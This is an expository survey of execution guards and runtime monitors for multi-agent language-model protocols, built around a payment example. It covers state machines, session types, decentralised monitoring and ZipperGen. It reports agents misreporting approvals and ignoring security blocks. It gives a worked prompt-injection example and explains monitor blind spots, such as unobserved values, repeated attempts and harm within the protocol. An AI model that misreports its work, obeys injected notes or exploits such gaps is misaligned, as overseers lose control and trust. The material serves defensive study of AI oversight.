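# Execution guards for multi-agent protocols, generated from specifications and from observed behaviour

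## What protocols and guards are, and what a guard can stop

An execution guard is software that sits between an AI agent and whatever the agent can affect. It checks each attempt by the agent to send a message or use a tool, and blocks those that break the rules. An agent is a program built around a large language model. The model takes in text (instructions, earlier messages, the results of earlier actions) and writes text back. The program turns part of that output into actions, which are either messages to other agents or tool calls. A tool call may run a database query, edit a file or move money. When several agents share a job, they need a protocol, a set of rules for which agent may send which message or take which action, and in what order.

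The easiest way to impose a protocol is to write it into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. A typical line would be "Do not pay until the approver has agreed." This makes a premature payment less likely, but the surrounding program does not enforce it. If the model writes the payment call anyway, the program carries it out like any other call.

### How teams of agents go wrong

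*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in about 200 traces from popular agent frameworks into 14 types. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one run. Later studies start from this taxonomy. In the first round of labelling, the annotators' agreement was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.88 only after they had rewritten the definitions of the types.

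The types fall into three groups. In the paper's April 2025 version, 41.77% of the failures are specification issues, in which agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, or do not recognise when to stop. Misalignment between agents accounts for 36.94%, and includes agents that withhold information, ignore another agent's input, or act against their own stated reasoning. The remaining 21.30% are verification failures, in which the agents stop too early or check their work badly or not at all.

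A guard can stop only some of the failures on that list. A repeated step or an early finish shows up in the order of messages, so a guard can catch it. When an agent fails to ask for clarification, a guard has nothing to block because the failure is a missing step. Cemri and colleagues also tried clarifying the role descriptions and changing how the agents were organised. ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, improved by 15.6%, but the team concluded that simple fixes would not make such systems reliable.

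Those measurements used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old models. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in settings where each agent works for a different person or company. One agent in a contract negotiation reported "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no approval record. In a software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package with the word BLOCK, but the agent acting as release engineer shipped the code anyway. A refusal sent as a message doesn't stop an action unless some component enforces it. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. Checking happened only where the protocol itself ran the check, as when an automatic comparison of two results returned a failure. Shekkizhar and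 colleagues caution that their data show which failures occur but do not give reliable rates for each model.

Those runs involved no outside attacker. When there is one, the main danger is prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in data that the agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring agent teams, maps both forms onto the Cemri taxonomy. In that mapping, an injected agent looks much like a malfunctioning one. It disobeys its task, drifts from the goal, withholds information or ignores its peers. A guard can therefore block a forbidden payment whether an attack or a malfunction caused it. However,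 an attacker who knows the protocol can aim for harm that doesn't violate it.

### A payment protocol as a state machine

In a payment protocol with three agents, a Requester asks for money, an Approver decides, and a Payer pays or declines. A finite-state machine describes this protocol as a list of states, with the steps each state permits and the state each step leads to.

| State | Permitted step | Next state |
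|---|---|---|
| Start | Requester sends request(amount) to Approver | Requested |
| Requested | Approver sends approve(amount) to Payer | Approved |
| Requested | Approver sends reject to Payer | Rejected |
| Approved | Payer sends paid to Requester | Done |
| Rejected | Payer sends declined to Requester | Done |

Any step without a row for the current state is a deviation. A monitor is a component that reads the trace as it grows, tracks the state and reports deviations. A guard is a monitor that can also block, change or hold back a step before it takes effect. To keep the example small, paid stands for both the bank transfer and the message that reports it. If only the message passed through the guard, the guard could block it only after the money had been sent.

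A correct run is request(90), approve(90), paid, which takes the machine from Start through Requested and Approved to Done. In a second run, the Payer tries to pay right after request(90), before any approval. The machine is still in Requested, which has no row for paid, so the guard blocks the transfer.

The third run is request(90), approve(900), paid. Every step has a row in the table and the machine ends in Done, even though the Approver approved ten times the sum requested. The table constrains the order of the messages but not the numbers in them. One repair is to have the machine store x when request(x) passes and allow approve(y) only if y equals x. The machine would still miss a Payer that transfers 900 after approve(90), because paid carries no amount and the trace is the same as an honest Payer's. To catch this, the protocol's designer would have to add the amount to that message,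 and something more trustworthy than the Payer would have to fill it in.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the general condition for when a monitor observes enough to reach correct verdicts. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives of a trace τ, and b(τ) the correct verdict on it. The observation is sufficient when obs(τ) = obs(τ′) always implies b(τ) = b(τ′), meaning that traces that look the same to the monitor always have the same correct verdict. The first and third runs above look identical to a monitor that reads only the kinds of message (request, approve, paid), but one is right and the other wrong, so no such monitor can judge both correctly.

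The same thing happens when two cases are open at once. Ferrando built a small test where an agent could send a report on an incident only after someone had approved that incident. The test contained eight reporting requests, six of them unsafe. When the guard received all events, each labelled by incident, it blocked the six unsafe requests and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the labels, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. When the guard received events only from the reporting tool, it blocked both legitimate reports because the approvals were recorded elsewhere. These constructed cases don't show how often such errors occur, but they show that missing information can make a guard allow unsafe actions or block legitimate ones. The test also included a report whose own text claimed approval. The guard ignored that claim, which was correct given the "Approved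 and filed" episode.

### What watching a run can enforce

Computer scientists worked out the limits of this kind of enforcement well before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Schneider modelled each mechanism as a security automaton, a state machine like the one above that can also have variables. The automaton receives each step as input before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that input, the program takes the step and the automaton updates its state; otherwise, the program halts.

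Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. More precisely, any run that breaks the property has some finite beginning from which every continuation also breaks it. "No payment without approval" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can undo the violation. A liveness property says that some good thing eventually happens. More precisely, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "Every request gets an answer" is a liveness property. However long the Requester has waited, the answer may still come, so the guard can never detect a violation.

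One of Schneider's examples is close to the payment protocol. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can forbid the service provider to do anything except serve that customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the provider can comply by doing nothing. A requirement to answer within ten minutes is technically a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone, but no guard can enforce it by halting a program, because the clock keeps running. If the limit is counted in program steps instead, a guard can enforce it, but only in the weak sense that it can stop everything before the limit passes.

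Practical guards do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that rewrite a program's stream of actions on its way out. A suppression automaton can drop a step and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add steps, and an edit automaton can do both. In the second payment run, an edit automaton could drop the premature transfer and keep the conversation open until the Approver replies. It could also send declined to the Requester in the Payer's name.

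*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same three researchers, proved that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. Suppose any run that performs an action must eventually perform an audit. The guard withholds every action while letting the program proceed as if each had succeeded, then releases the whole batch when the audit arrives. If no audit ever arrives, the guard releases nothing, and an empty run satisfies the rule. This method also needs moments when no obligation is outstanding. If a new expense request always arrives before the Payer has answered the last one, there is no such moment, and a guard that waited for one would hold the batch forever.

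A more serious obstacle is that a language-model agent normally needs the result of one action before it chooses the next. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email when the program's next move depends on the reply. Their earlier report proves that if the guard must pass each legitimate step before it considers the next, and the program may attempt steps in any order, then a guard that can suppress or insert steps can still enforce only safety properties. Insertion is also limited because a guard without the Approver's signing key cannot produce a signed approval. So in most agent systems, a guard can block a bad step but cannot make the agent take the right one.

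Even stopping a step requires certain conditions. Schneider lists control over the program, isolation (the program cannot tamper with the automaton) and complete mediation, which requires every relevant step to pass through the check. Coverage, the share of an agent system's real actions that pass through the guard, measures how far real deployments fall short of complete mediation. Ferrando adds two conditions that matter for agents working in parallel and over networks. The guard must check and release a step as a single operation, or a second agent may change the situation in between. A guard that crashes or times out must also block steps, since one that fails open gives no protection during the failure.

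Schneider's automaton ends the run when it blocks a step. A gate can instead reject only the current step and keep the true history. After the gate blocks the premature payment, the state stays at Requested, approve(90) can still arrive, and the second attempt to pay succeeds. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects because a blocked attempt belongs in the audit log but should not count as a payment. Wiping the monitor's memory after each rejection would be a mistake, since it may also erase an approval, or the withdrawal of one, that later decisions need.

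### Rules from a specification and rules from past runs

In the first family of guards, a person writes the table of permitted steps as a formal description of the protocol, and software turns that description into a running monitor. Some systems first apply projection, which derives each agent's own part from the description of the whole. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several guards that work from written rules. One is AgentSpec, a small language in which developers state what an agent may not do. It prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of the cases tested with coding agents.

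These guards depend on the description being right. If its writer forgot that the Payer may decline an approved payment because the account is empty, the guard will block a sensible message, as the table above would. The guards also depend on the symbols in the description matching events in the world. Schneider saw this problem even in the simple rule "no sending after reading a file", because a program may have many ways to send, some of them obscure, and the rule covers only those its author has found. An agent with access to a command line has a great many ways to send.

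The second family of guards learns the table from runs that developers record during a trial or staging period. An algorithm extracts the sequences, typical arguments or probabilities to treat as normal. This helps when nobody knows the protocol exactly, because nobody has to write it down. A learned guard can also pick up regularities that a specification's author would not think to state. If requests during staging ranged from 20 to 200, an approval for 900 stands out even without a rule that compares the approved amount with the requested one.

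In exchange, the developer has to trust the recordings. If the Approver never rejected anything during staging, the guard has no example of a rejection, and the first legitimate one looks like an attack. If even one run with payment before approval got into the recordings, the guard may learn that order as acceptable. Agents also change when developers swap the model or add a tool, and the old recordings are then a poor guide to normal behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues list two of these difficulties among the open problems for any guarantee about agents: estimating probabilities from traces that are not independent samples, and keeping the guarantee valid as a deployment drifts.

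Their main argument, which applies to both families, is that some facts that decide whether an action is safe do not exist yet, or are not available, when the guard makes its check. In their example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms may satisfy every policy, but one of the rooms may turn out to be closed for a clinical procedure, which no examination of the plan alone could reveal. They conclude that safe deployment needs separate checks at a minimum of three stages. One can accept the point about timing without accepting that three is the minimum. In the payment protocol, a guard that compares amounts cannot detect that the invoice behind the request is a forgery.

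### Missed violations and false blocks

Ligatti and colleagues require an ideal guard to be sound and transparent. A sound guard lets through only behaviour that obeys the rules, and a transparent guard preserves the meaning of runs that already obey them. Real guards fall short on both counts, and two rates measure the shortfall. The missed-violation rate is the share of forbidden steps that the guard lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate steps that it stops. Some papers use the terms false acceptance and false rejection. Neither rate means much alone, because a guard that blocks everything has a missed-violation rate of zero.

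How the two combine depends on how common violations are. Suppose the agents attempt 10,000 steps in a month and 10 of them are forbidden. The guard has a missed-violation rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%, which sounds respectable. It stops 9 of the 10 forbidden steps. It also stops 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 legitimate ones. Of roughly 109 blocks, 9 are justified, about one in twelve. If a person spends five minutes on each, the month's review takes nine hours, an hour for every violation caught. Halving the missed-violation rate would catch, on average, half a violation more. Halving the false-block rate would save 50 needless interruptions. In general, with p for the share of steps that are forbidden, m for the missed-violation rate and f for the false-block rate, the justified share of all blocks is

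p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is small, the share of blocks that are false depends mainly on f. If 1,000 of the 10,000 steps had been forbidden, the same guard would have made 900 justified blocks and 90 false ones, a ratio few people would complain about.

The rate reported for a guard can also differ greatly depending on whether it counts steps or whole runs. A guard that wrongly stops 1% of legitimate steps will interrupt about 26% of legitimate 30-step runs if its errors are independent.

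The small p above describes ordinary traffic, but an attacker can keep trying. If a guard misses 10% of violations, ten independent attempts at a forbidden payment have a 65% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from each block should do better.

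## Scribble: message monitors generated for an ocean-observing network

The guard in the payment example kept a single table and received every message. That is hard to arrange when the Requester, the Approver and the Payer run on different machines, because a message between two of them need not pass through the third. Multiparty session types, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone introduced in 2008, avoid the need for a central guard. A developer describes the whole conversation once, in a global protocol. Projection derives a local protocol for each participant, and a compiler turns each local protocol into a finite-state monitor. Each monitor runs alongside its participant and checks only the messages that participant sends or receives.

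Session types began as a way to check programs before they run. This works poorly for Python, and not at all for another organisation's code that nobody can inspect. Neykova (2017), in *Multiparty Session Types for Dynamic Verification of Distributed Systems*, therefore checks programs while they run. The global protocols are written in Scribble, a protocol language based on multiparty session types. The participants are ordinary programs, not language-model agents.

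### Projecting the payment protocol

In Scribble, the payment protocol looks like this:

```
global protocol Payment(role Requester, role Approver, role Payer) {
  request(amount:int) from Requester to Approver;
  choice at Approver {
    approve(amount:int) from Approver to Payer;
    paid() from Payer to Requester;
  } or {
    reject() from Approver to Payer;
    declined() from Payer to Requester;
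  }
}
```

To project the protocol onto one participant, the Scribble tools keep the lines that involve that participant, mark each as a send or a receive, and drop the rest. The branches stay in place.

For the Approver, this gives: receive request, then send either approve or reject to the Payer. The Requester sends request and then receives either paid or declined. The Requester has no part in the Approver's message to the Payer, but it still learns the outcome, because the Payer's two possible answers have different names. For the Payer, the request line disappears altogether. Each branch now begins with a message from the Approver, so the Payer's local protocol starts by waiting for one of two messages. Compiled into a monitor, it has four rows:

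| State | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Receive approve(int) from Approver | Approved |
| Waiting | Receive reject from Approver | Rejected |
| Approved | Send paid to Requester | End |
| Rejected | Send declined to Requester | End |

Suppose the Payer tries to send paid right after the Requester has asked for money. The monitor looks up the pair "Waiting, send paid to Requester", finds no row, and blocks the message. It does this without having received the request.

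The Approver's monitor blocks any approve message that does not answer a request, a check the Payer's monitor cannot make. Both monitors are therefore needed to enforce the full rule that no payment is made without a request and an approval.

Scribble lets a developer attach a condition to a message, such as a maximum size for a data packet. The monitor passes the condition to a separate program that evaluates it. A condition that the approved amount equals the requested amount would have to go into the Approver's monitor, since no other monitor receives both amounts.

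Some global protocols have no projection. Suppose the Approver sends its decision to the Requester but not to the Payer, and the designer still expects the Payer to send paid after an approval and declined after a rejection. This seems reasonable as a global description, but projecting it onto the Payer removes the approve and reject lines. The Payer must then send paid in one case and declined in the other, without receiving any message that identifies the case. The Scribble tools reject such a protocol before anything runs, because every participant whose behaviour depends on a choice must be able to learn the outcome, directly or through someone else's message.

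### Remote calls in the Ocean Observatories Initiative

The Ocean Observatories Initiative is a research infrastructure that gathers data from a large network of ocean sensors and delivers them to scientists. Its designers wanted monitors to regulate the behaviour of third-party applications on the platform. Demangeon, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Practical interruptible conversations*, and Neykova describe how Scribble monitors became part of the platform.

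Services on the platform used remote procedure calls, in which one program sends a request and another replies. The researchers added their monitor to the chain of components that already handled the platform's messages. They then rebuilt the remote-call library on top of the Scribble software but kept its interface the same, so application programmers didn't have to change anything. The monitors then checked every remote call.

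The protocol behind those calls was just a request followed by a reply. The researchers also wrote Scribble versions of richer protocols from the project, including a negotiation and a procedure for gaining sensor access. Moving the platform's own complex applications onto these protocols was still "the next step" when both works appeared.

The monitors were part of a release of the platform, and Neykova mentions the experience of running them inside the system. But both works evaluate them only with laboratory timings and sample protocols. Neither work reports figures from daily operation, such as how many calls the monitors checked, how many violations they caught or how often they stopped a legitimate message. The case is good evidence that generated monitors can fit into a large existing system without changes to its applications, but it doesn't show how often they miss violations or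 block legitimate messages in use.

Each timing test ran 100 times, with a client, a server and a message broker on separate machines. Ten remote calls took 0.103 seconds with the original library, 0.108 seconds with the new library and its monitors switched off, and 0.122 seconds with the monitors on. The published overhead of 13% is the increase from the second figure to the third. The increase over the original library is about 18%, or roughly two milliseconds per call.

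Most of the time the monitor added went into building the state machine from the Scribble text at the start of each conversation. This took between 6 and 20 milliseconds for twelve sample protocols of 8 to 26 lines. The setup time matters less in longer conversations, and over 1,000 repetitions of a request and reply the monitors added less than 1% overhead. A language-model agent often needs seconds to choose its next step, so delays of this size would hardly matter.

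### Interrupts and time limits

The sensor-access procedure exposed a gap in the theory. A user's program asks a controller for access to a sensor for a fixed time, such as an hour. The controller starts a proxy program that streams the sensor's readings to the user. The user may pause, resume or stop the stream at any moment, and the controller may end the session when the time is up.

Standard session types forbid this, because they require one participant to make each choice and announce it to the others. Here, the proxy may send a reading just as the user sends pause and the controller sends timeout. A simple monitor that had moved to a "paused" state would then treat readings still in transit as violations, even though no participant had broken the protocol.

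Demangeon and colleagues added interruptible blocks to Scribble. Each message carries an identifier for its block. When an interrupt closes a block, the software at each end discards late messages from that block and continues. They proved that the conversation as a whole still follows the global protocol, even though each participant's software handles the interrupt separately.

Discarding late messages is harmless for most sensor readings but would be a bad rule for payments. If the Requester cancels while paid is in transit, the money has already gone, and discarding the message leaves the Requester unaware that the payment was made. For the milder problem of missing readings, the designers suggest that resume could carry the number of the last reading received, so that the proxy can resend the rest. A payment protocol would need something stronger, such as a refund branch for a cancellation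 that comes too late.

The monitor for the sensor protocol needs no clock, because the controller keeps the time and announces the end with an ordinary message. *Timed runtime monitoring for multiparty conversations* (Neykova, Bocchi and Yoshida, 2017) further extends Scribble with clocks, so that monitors can check time limits themselves. A protocol can reset a clock and require a message to occur while the clock's reading is within given bounds, and the monitors check this timing along with the order of messages. Such a monitor can detect that the Approver has missed its deadline but, as with the deadlines in Schneider's analysis, it cannot make the Approver answer.

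### Guarantees when every participant has a monitor

Bocchi and colleagues worked out the theory behind these monitors, and Neykova summarises the five properties they proved:

- **Local safety:** a monitored program respects its local protocol, whatever its code tries to do.
- **Local transparency:** a program that already behaves well behaves the same with the monitor as without it.
- **Global safety:** if every participant behaves as though monitored, the whole system satisfies the global protocol.
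- **Global transparency:** a fully monitored network behaves like an unmonitored one whose programs are all correct.
- **Session fidelity:** the messages in transit continue to match the global protocol as the conversation advances.

This holds without a central component watching the whole conversation, but the results for the whole network depend on every participant being monitored. If the Approver has no monitor, it can send approve when nobody has asked for money, and the Payer's monitor will accept the message as the legitimate start of its own local protocol.

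The monitors also need the isolation that Schneider required. In the Ocean Observatories Initiative, they ran inside the programs they checked, which is a reasonable defence against bugs but a weak one against a hostile program that could try to remove the check or send messages around it. Neykova's design also allows external monitors. A participant may then send messages only to an entry point at the message broker, and everything that arrives there goes through a separate monitor.

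*NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, 2026) moves the monitors further away still, into the network switches. Its software compiles each local protocol into a table for a programmable switch, which drops any packet that the table does not allow. A switch has too little memory to hold messages back until their turn comes, so the table has to allow for different arrival orders. In one example, a bookshop service requests reviews from one service and details from another, and expects the reviews first. Either answer may arrive first over a real network, so the table accepts both orders. Some looping protocols let one sender run arbitrarily far ahead of another. Their tables would need infinitely many states, so NEST does not compile them.

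Larsen and colleagues tested ten protocols with two to seven participants in a simulated network. On a reliable network, the monitors rejected nothing from correct programs. In the bookshop test, which used a faulty program and a transport without retransmission, they dropped the 100 forbidden packets and passed the 800 legitimate ones. When the researchers made the network lose, duplicate and delay packets, the monitors rejected some packets from correct programs, including 315 in an auction protocol. These had arrived out of order, and the senders' network software retransmitted them, so all 2,800 legitimate packets eventually got through. The researchers planted the faults themselves, so the tests show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how well it would withstand an inventive attacker. One known weakness is that packets with old sequence numbers pass the switch as retransmissions,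 and the receiving program has to ignore them.

The switch also reads only a short header with the sender, the receiver and the name of the message, so it can't check the values a message carries. It would drop a `paid` message that arrives too early, but it would pass `approve(900)` in answer to `request(90)`.

### Silent participants and black boxes

NEST comes with a proof that its monitors never reject a message from a network of well-behaved programs. The proof assumes an idealised network and a protocol in which every message is eventually consumed and any two participants take turns. There is no proof that the monitors reject every bad message, and Larsen and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible to guarantee both properties.

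Their suspicion rests on an earlier result by Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021). *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice* studies protocols between two parties, with a monitor on the channel between them that has no access to the code of the program it checks. It calls a monitor sound if it flags only programs that break their session type, and complete if it flags every such program. Soundness in this sense is close to what Ligatti and colleagues call transparency. The paper proves that no monitor can be both sound and complete, except for the empty protocol, in which nobody sends anything.

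Suppose it is the Approver's turn to answer the Payer. One Approver is slow and will answer correctly in a minute, while another has stopped for good. The monitor receives nothing from either until an answer comes, so it can't flag the dead Approver without also flagging the slow one. This is Ferrando's condition again, because two cases that look the same need different verdicts. The second half of the proof is about a program that can handle only some of the messages it ought to accept. For example, a Payer that handles approve but has no code for reject looks correct as long as every request succeeds.

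The result is less discouraging for a guard than it sounds, because the monitors that Bartolo Burlò and colleagues generate do flag messages with the wrong name or data type. The violations they miss are mostly failures to act or to accept a message. Using timeouts to catch these failures would produce false alarms in this model. If the protocol itself sets a deadline, however, a late answer is a violation, and a timed monitor can flag it.

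van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre (2023), in *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols*, extended the theory to conversations among several black boxes, which are components with unknown code but observable behaviour. They also handle protocols that ordinary projection rejects. In their example, a server tells a client either to log in or to quit. If the client logs in, it sends a password to an authorisation service. If it quits, the service hears nothing and cannot know that the conversation is over. Their monitors solve this by forwarding the outcome of the choice to the participants that depend on it. The same device would repair the unprojectable payment protocol above: the Requester's monitor would pass the Approver's decision on to the Payer, provided that the Payer's program could read it.

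Their main theorem is that the whole network follows the protocol if each monitored component satisfies its role. Satisfying a role includes sending a message when one is due, so somebody has to establish in advance that the black box will do this. Observation alone cannot establish it, for the reason Bartolo Burlò and colleagues give. The theorem therefore covers components with unknown code only if there is some reason to trust them. The monitors also respond to a violation more harshly than those of Bocchi and colleagues, which drop the bad message and leave the rest of the conversation intact. Here, an error signal replaces the offending component and spreads to all the others.

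### Assumptions that a language-model agent breaks

van den Heuvel and colleagues assume little about a black box. It takes only finitely many internal steps in a row, it is never ready to send and to receive at the same moment, and it does nothing after the conversation ends. A language-model agent can break all three assumptions. It may call its model in a loop without ever producing a message, accept a cancellation while it is about to send, or start a follow-up after the protocol has finished. A developer can write a wrapper around the agent that imposes these limits. No wrapper can ensure that the agent satisfies its role, because its next message depends on everything in its prompt and often on random sampling. Local safety survives, since it requires nothing of the program inside the monitor. The promise that the conversation will get anywhere does not.

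NEST's monitors for TCP, the usual protocol for reliable connections, permanently close the session after one violation instead of rejecting only the offending message. This matters little for an ordinary program that conforms to its session type, because it never triggers the monitor. But an agent that occasionally attempts a step too early would often get it right on a second try, so closing the session would turn many small mistakes into failed runs.

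The theory also assumes that participants affect one another only through messages. A Payer with direct access to the bank can transfer the money without ever sending `paid`, and no monitor in the network will detect a violation. To prevent this, the developer has to make the bank a participant and monitor the channel between it and the Payer.

Prompt injection breaks the assumption that a message's contents cannot change how its receiver works, and this assumption is the hardest to restore. Suppose the request message had a field for a note, and the Requester wrote in it that the finance director had already approved the payment and that the Approver should confirm at once. The monitor would pass the message because its name, type and place in the order are all correct. If the Approver were a language model and followed the note, it would send a correctly formed approve message, and the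 Payer's monitor would let the payment through.

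## DecAMon and Causal Past Logic: monitoring without a central observer

Scribble gives every participant its own monitor, which is enough for the payment protocol because each message involves an agent that took part in the previous one. That agent's monitor observes both messages and can check their order. Other protocols lack this link. For example, a protocol might require A to send m1 to B before C sends m2 to D. If C sends m2 too early, the monitors of A and B still observe the m1 they expect, and those of C and D observe the m2 they expect, so all four accept a run that violates the protocol.

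Monitors can miss a violated choice in the same way. *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017; MAS stands for multi-agent system) gives the example of two students writing a paper. If the results are good, Alice asks their supervisor, Dave, to meet. Otherwise, Carol asks Bob. If both messages are sent, no monitor that watches only one agent can detect the violation.

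A central monitor would catch both errors, but every agent would have to be within its reach. In *Efficient Verification of MASs with Projections*, Ancona, Briola and colleagues describe an aid convoy escorted by drones. A low-flying drone does most of its work near the ground but has to climb to reach the distant control centre. They proposed one monitor for each group of agents. Their procedure could show that a grouping loses part of the protocol, but it could not guarantee that a grouping keeps all of it. The DecAMon algorithm finds groupings that are guaranteed to keep the whole protocol.

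### Trace expressions on the JADE platform

DecAMon takes as input a protocol written as a trace expression, a formula that describes a set of permitted traces. The formulas have six building blocks:

- ε: nothing more happens.
- e:T: event e happens, and the rest of the trace follows T.
- T₁·T₂: a trace of T₁, then a trace of T₂.
- T₁∨T₂: a trace of either one.
- T₁∧T₂: a trace that both allow.
- T₁|T₂: a trace of each, interleaved in any way.

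The formula for the payment protocol is request:((approve:paid:ε) ∨ (reject:declined:ε)). The monitor uses this formula as its state. When request arrives, the monitor removes it and keeps (approve:paid:ε) ∨ (reject:declined:ε). If approve arrives next, paid:ε remains. An event that the current formula does not allow next is a deviation. A formula may also contain itself, which gives loops. Some of these formulas describe patterns that no finite-state machine can recognise, such as a run of requests followed by the same number of answers.

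As written, the formula ignores the amounts. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2017), in *Parametric Runtime Verification of Multiagent Systems*, added variables. If the protocol contains request(X) and later approve(X), then when request(90) arrives, the monitor replaces X with 90 in the rest of the protocol, so approve(900) no longer matches. They used this to monitor an auction with up to 500 bidders. With more bidders, the monitor reported false violations because the platform stopped delivering messages in order.

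That platform was JADE, a Java framework for multi-agent systems that long predates language-model agents. *Distributed Runtime Verification of JADE Multiagent Systems*, by Briola, Mascardi and Ancona, describes an earlier JADE monitor that used a forerunner of trace expressions and had the same trouble with order. It extends the Sniffer, a JADE tool that copies messages as agents exchange them. Because the copies sometimes arrive out of order, the monitor collects them and checks a batch every 100 milliseconds. By then the agents have already acted on the messages, so the monitor can report a deviation but can't block it.

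Briola and colleagues tried it on a system that the Italian company Ansaldo STS used to allocate tracks to trains in stations. The monitor detected the errors they planted and raised no alarm on clean runs. The test was small, with one train reserving a path through a six-node station in runs of 12 to 20 messages. Monitoring made those runs take between 2.3 and 2.9 times as long, and nearly all of the slowdown came from the Sniffer. False alarms could still occur in one case, when a newly started agent sent messages before the monitor began to capture them. The monitor would then treat the missing messages as a violation.

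### Which agents must share a monitor

DecAMon calls a pair of events in a protocol formula a critical point if no agent takes part in both and the protocol either places one directly after the other or offers them as the opening events of two alternatives. For each critical point, one agent from the first event must share a monitor with one agent from the second. The algorithm collects these constraints from the formula and merges overlapping groups of agents.

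The opening example is m1:m2:ε. The agents in m1 are A and B, those in m2 are C and D, and the two sets don't overlap, so (m1, m2) is a critical point. There are four ways to satisfy it:

| Shared monitor | Separate monitors |
|---|---|
| A and C | B, D |
| A and D | B, C |
| B and C | A, D |
| B and D | A, C |

In the top row, projecting the protocol onto A and C keeps every message that involves either of them, which gives m1:m2:ε again. The shared monitor's formula begins with m1, so it reports a deviation if C sends m2 first. The payment protocol has no critical points, so DecAMon would give each of its agents a separate monitor.

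Ferrando and colleagues proved that a central monitor detects a violation at a critical point exactly when one of the group monitors does.

This result depends on how finely the protocol describes communication. So far, sending and receiving have counted as one event. If the protocol treats them separately, a sending event involves only the sender and a receiving event only the receiver. The example then has four events in a row, no two of which share an agent, and the constraints put A, B, C and D into a single group, so monitoring is no longer decentralised. Ferrando and colleagues note that assumptions about the network can relax such constraints. If the network guarantees that nobody receives a message before its sender has sent it, the monitors only need to check that C sends after B receives, and a shared monitor for B and C is enough.

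The number of possible groupings can grow quickly. DecAMon found 5,632 groupings for one test protocol with nine messages among 15 agents. Listing them all took about two minutes, but the first appeared after 9 milliseconds, and any one of them is safe to use. The published experiments time this computation on eleven protocols but don't run the resulting monitors on misbehaving agents.

A group monitor is still a central observer for the agents in its group. The monitor for A and C has to determine whether m1 or m2 came first, and if the two agents run on different machines, network delays can reverse the order in which their reports arrive. The theorem assumes that the order of events is known, and the JADE experiments show what happens when the platform gets that order wrong.

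### When some messages are invisible

A monitor can end up in the position of the opening example even when the protocol's messages form an unbroken chain. *Agent Interaction Protocols*, by Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues, describes a bookshop protocol in which Alice asks Barbara over WhatsApp to buy a book, Barbara emails Carol to reserve it, and Carol asks Dave over WhatsApp whether it is in stock. Each message follows from the last, but a monitor without access to email can observe only Alice's message to Barbara and then Carol's message to Dave, which is m1 followed by m2.

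A monitor that required the email would report a violation in every run, so Ancona and colleagues rewrite the protocol to fit what the monitor can observe. The developer gives each event a likelihood L that the monitor will observe it when it happens, and sets a threshold. The rewriting keeps an event if L is above the threshold, deletes it if L is zero, and otherwise makes it optional by replacing e:T with (e:ε ∨ ε)·T. A central monitor can use the rewritten protocol directly, but separate monitors may need a new grouping because deleting the email has created a critical point.

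The threshold determines which kind of error the monitor makes. Suppose the monitor observes 95% of the approvals in the payment protocol. With a threshold of 0.9, approve stays compulsory, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of approved payments. With a threshold of 0.97, approve becomes optional, and the monitor accepts every payment made without approval. The rewriting can therefore remove a rule whose only purpose is to require approval. The reported tests, on an auction and a standard communication protocol, check that the program rewrites formulas correctly but do not measure how many violations the rewritten protocols miss.

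A later method, presented by Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022) in *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps*, keeps more information. It assumes that the monitors can detect that an event occurred even if they can't tell which. For each such gap, each group monitor lists the events that its part of the protocol allows, with a probability for each, and the monitors rule out candidates together. If one monitor allows e1 or e2 and another allows e2 or e3, and a later event is possible only after e2, both are left with e2.

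All the candidates come from the protocol, so the method is biased towards treating the hidden event as legitimate. If a protocol permits only the event a, the monitors will fill every gap with a and may never detect that the agent did b. The method also needs all the monitors to register each gap at the same moment, which the paper calls a serious limitation.

### ZipperGen: agent programs generated from a chart

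The approaches so far add monitors to agents that already exist. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes ZipperGen, a Python framework for language-model workflows that instead generates the part of each agent that sends and receives messages. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant, with its events in order from top to bottom, and an arrow for each message. The developer writes one global workflow that represents a set of such charts, and ZipperGen projects it into a local program for each participant, much as Scribble projects a global protocol into local ones.

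The workflow language treats a model call, a tool call or a human's answer as an opaque action with typed inputs and outputs, and with no assumption about which output it returns. The local program determines when to call the model and where to send the result, so the model can write a bad approval but cannot send one out of turn. A tool that moves money, however, does so inside the action, so it can still move the money at the wrong moment if the developer put the call in the wrong place.

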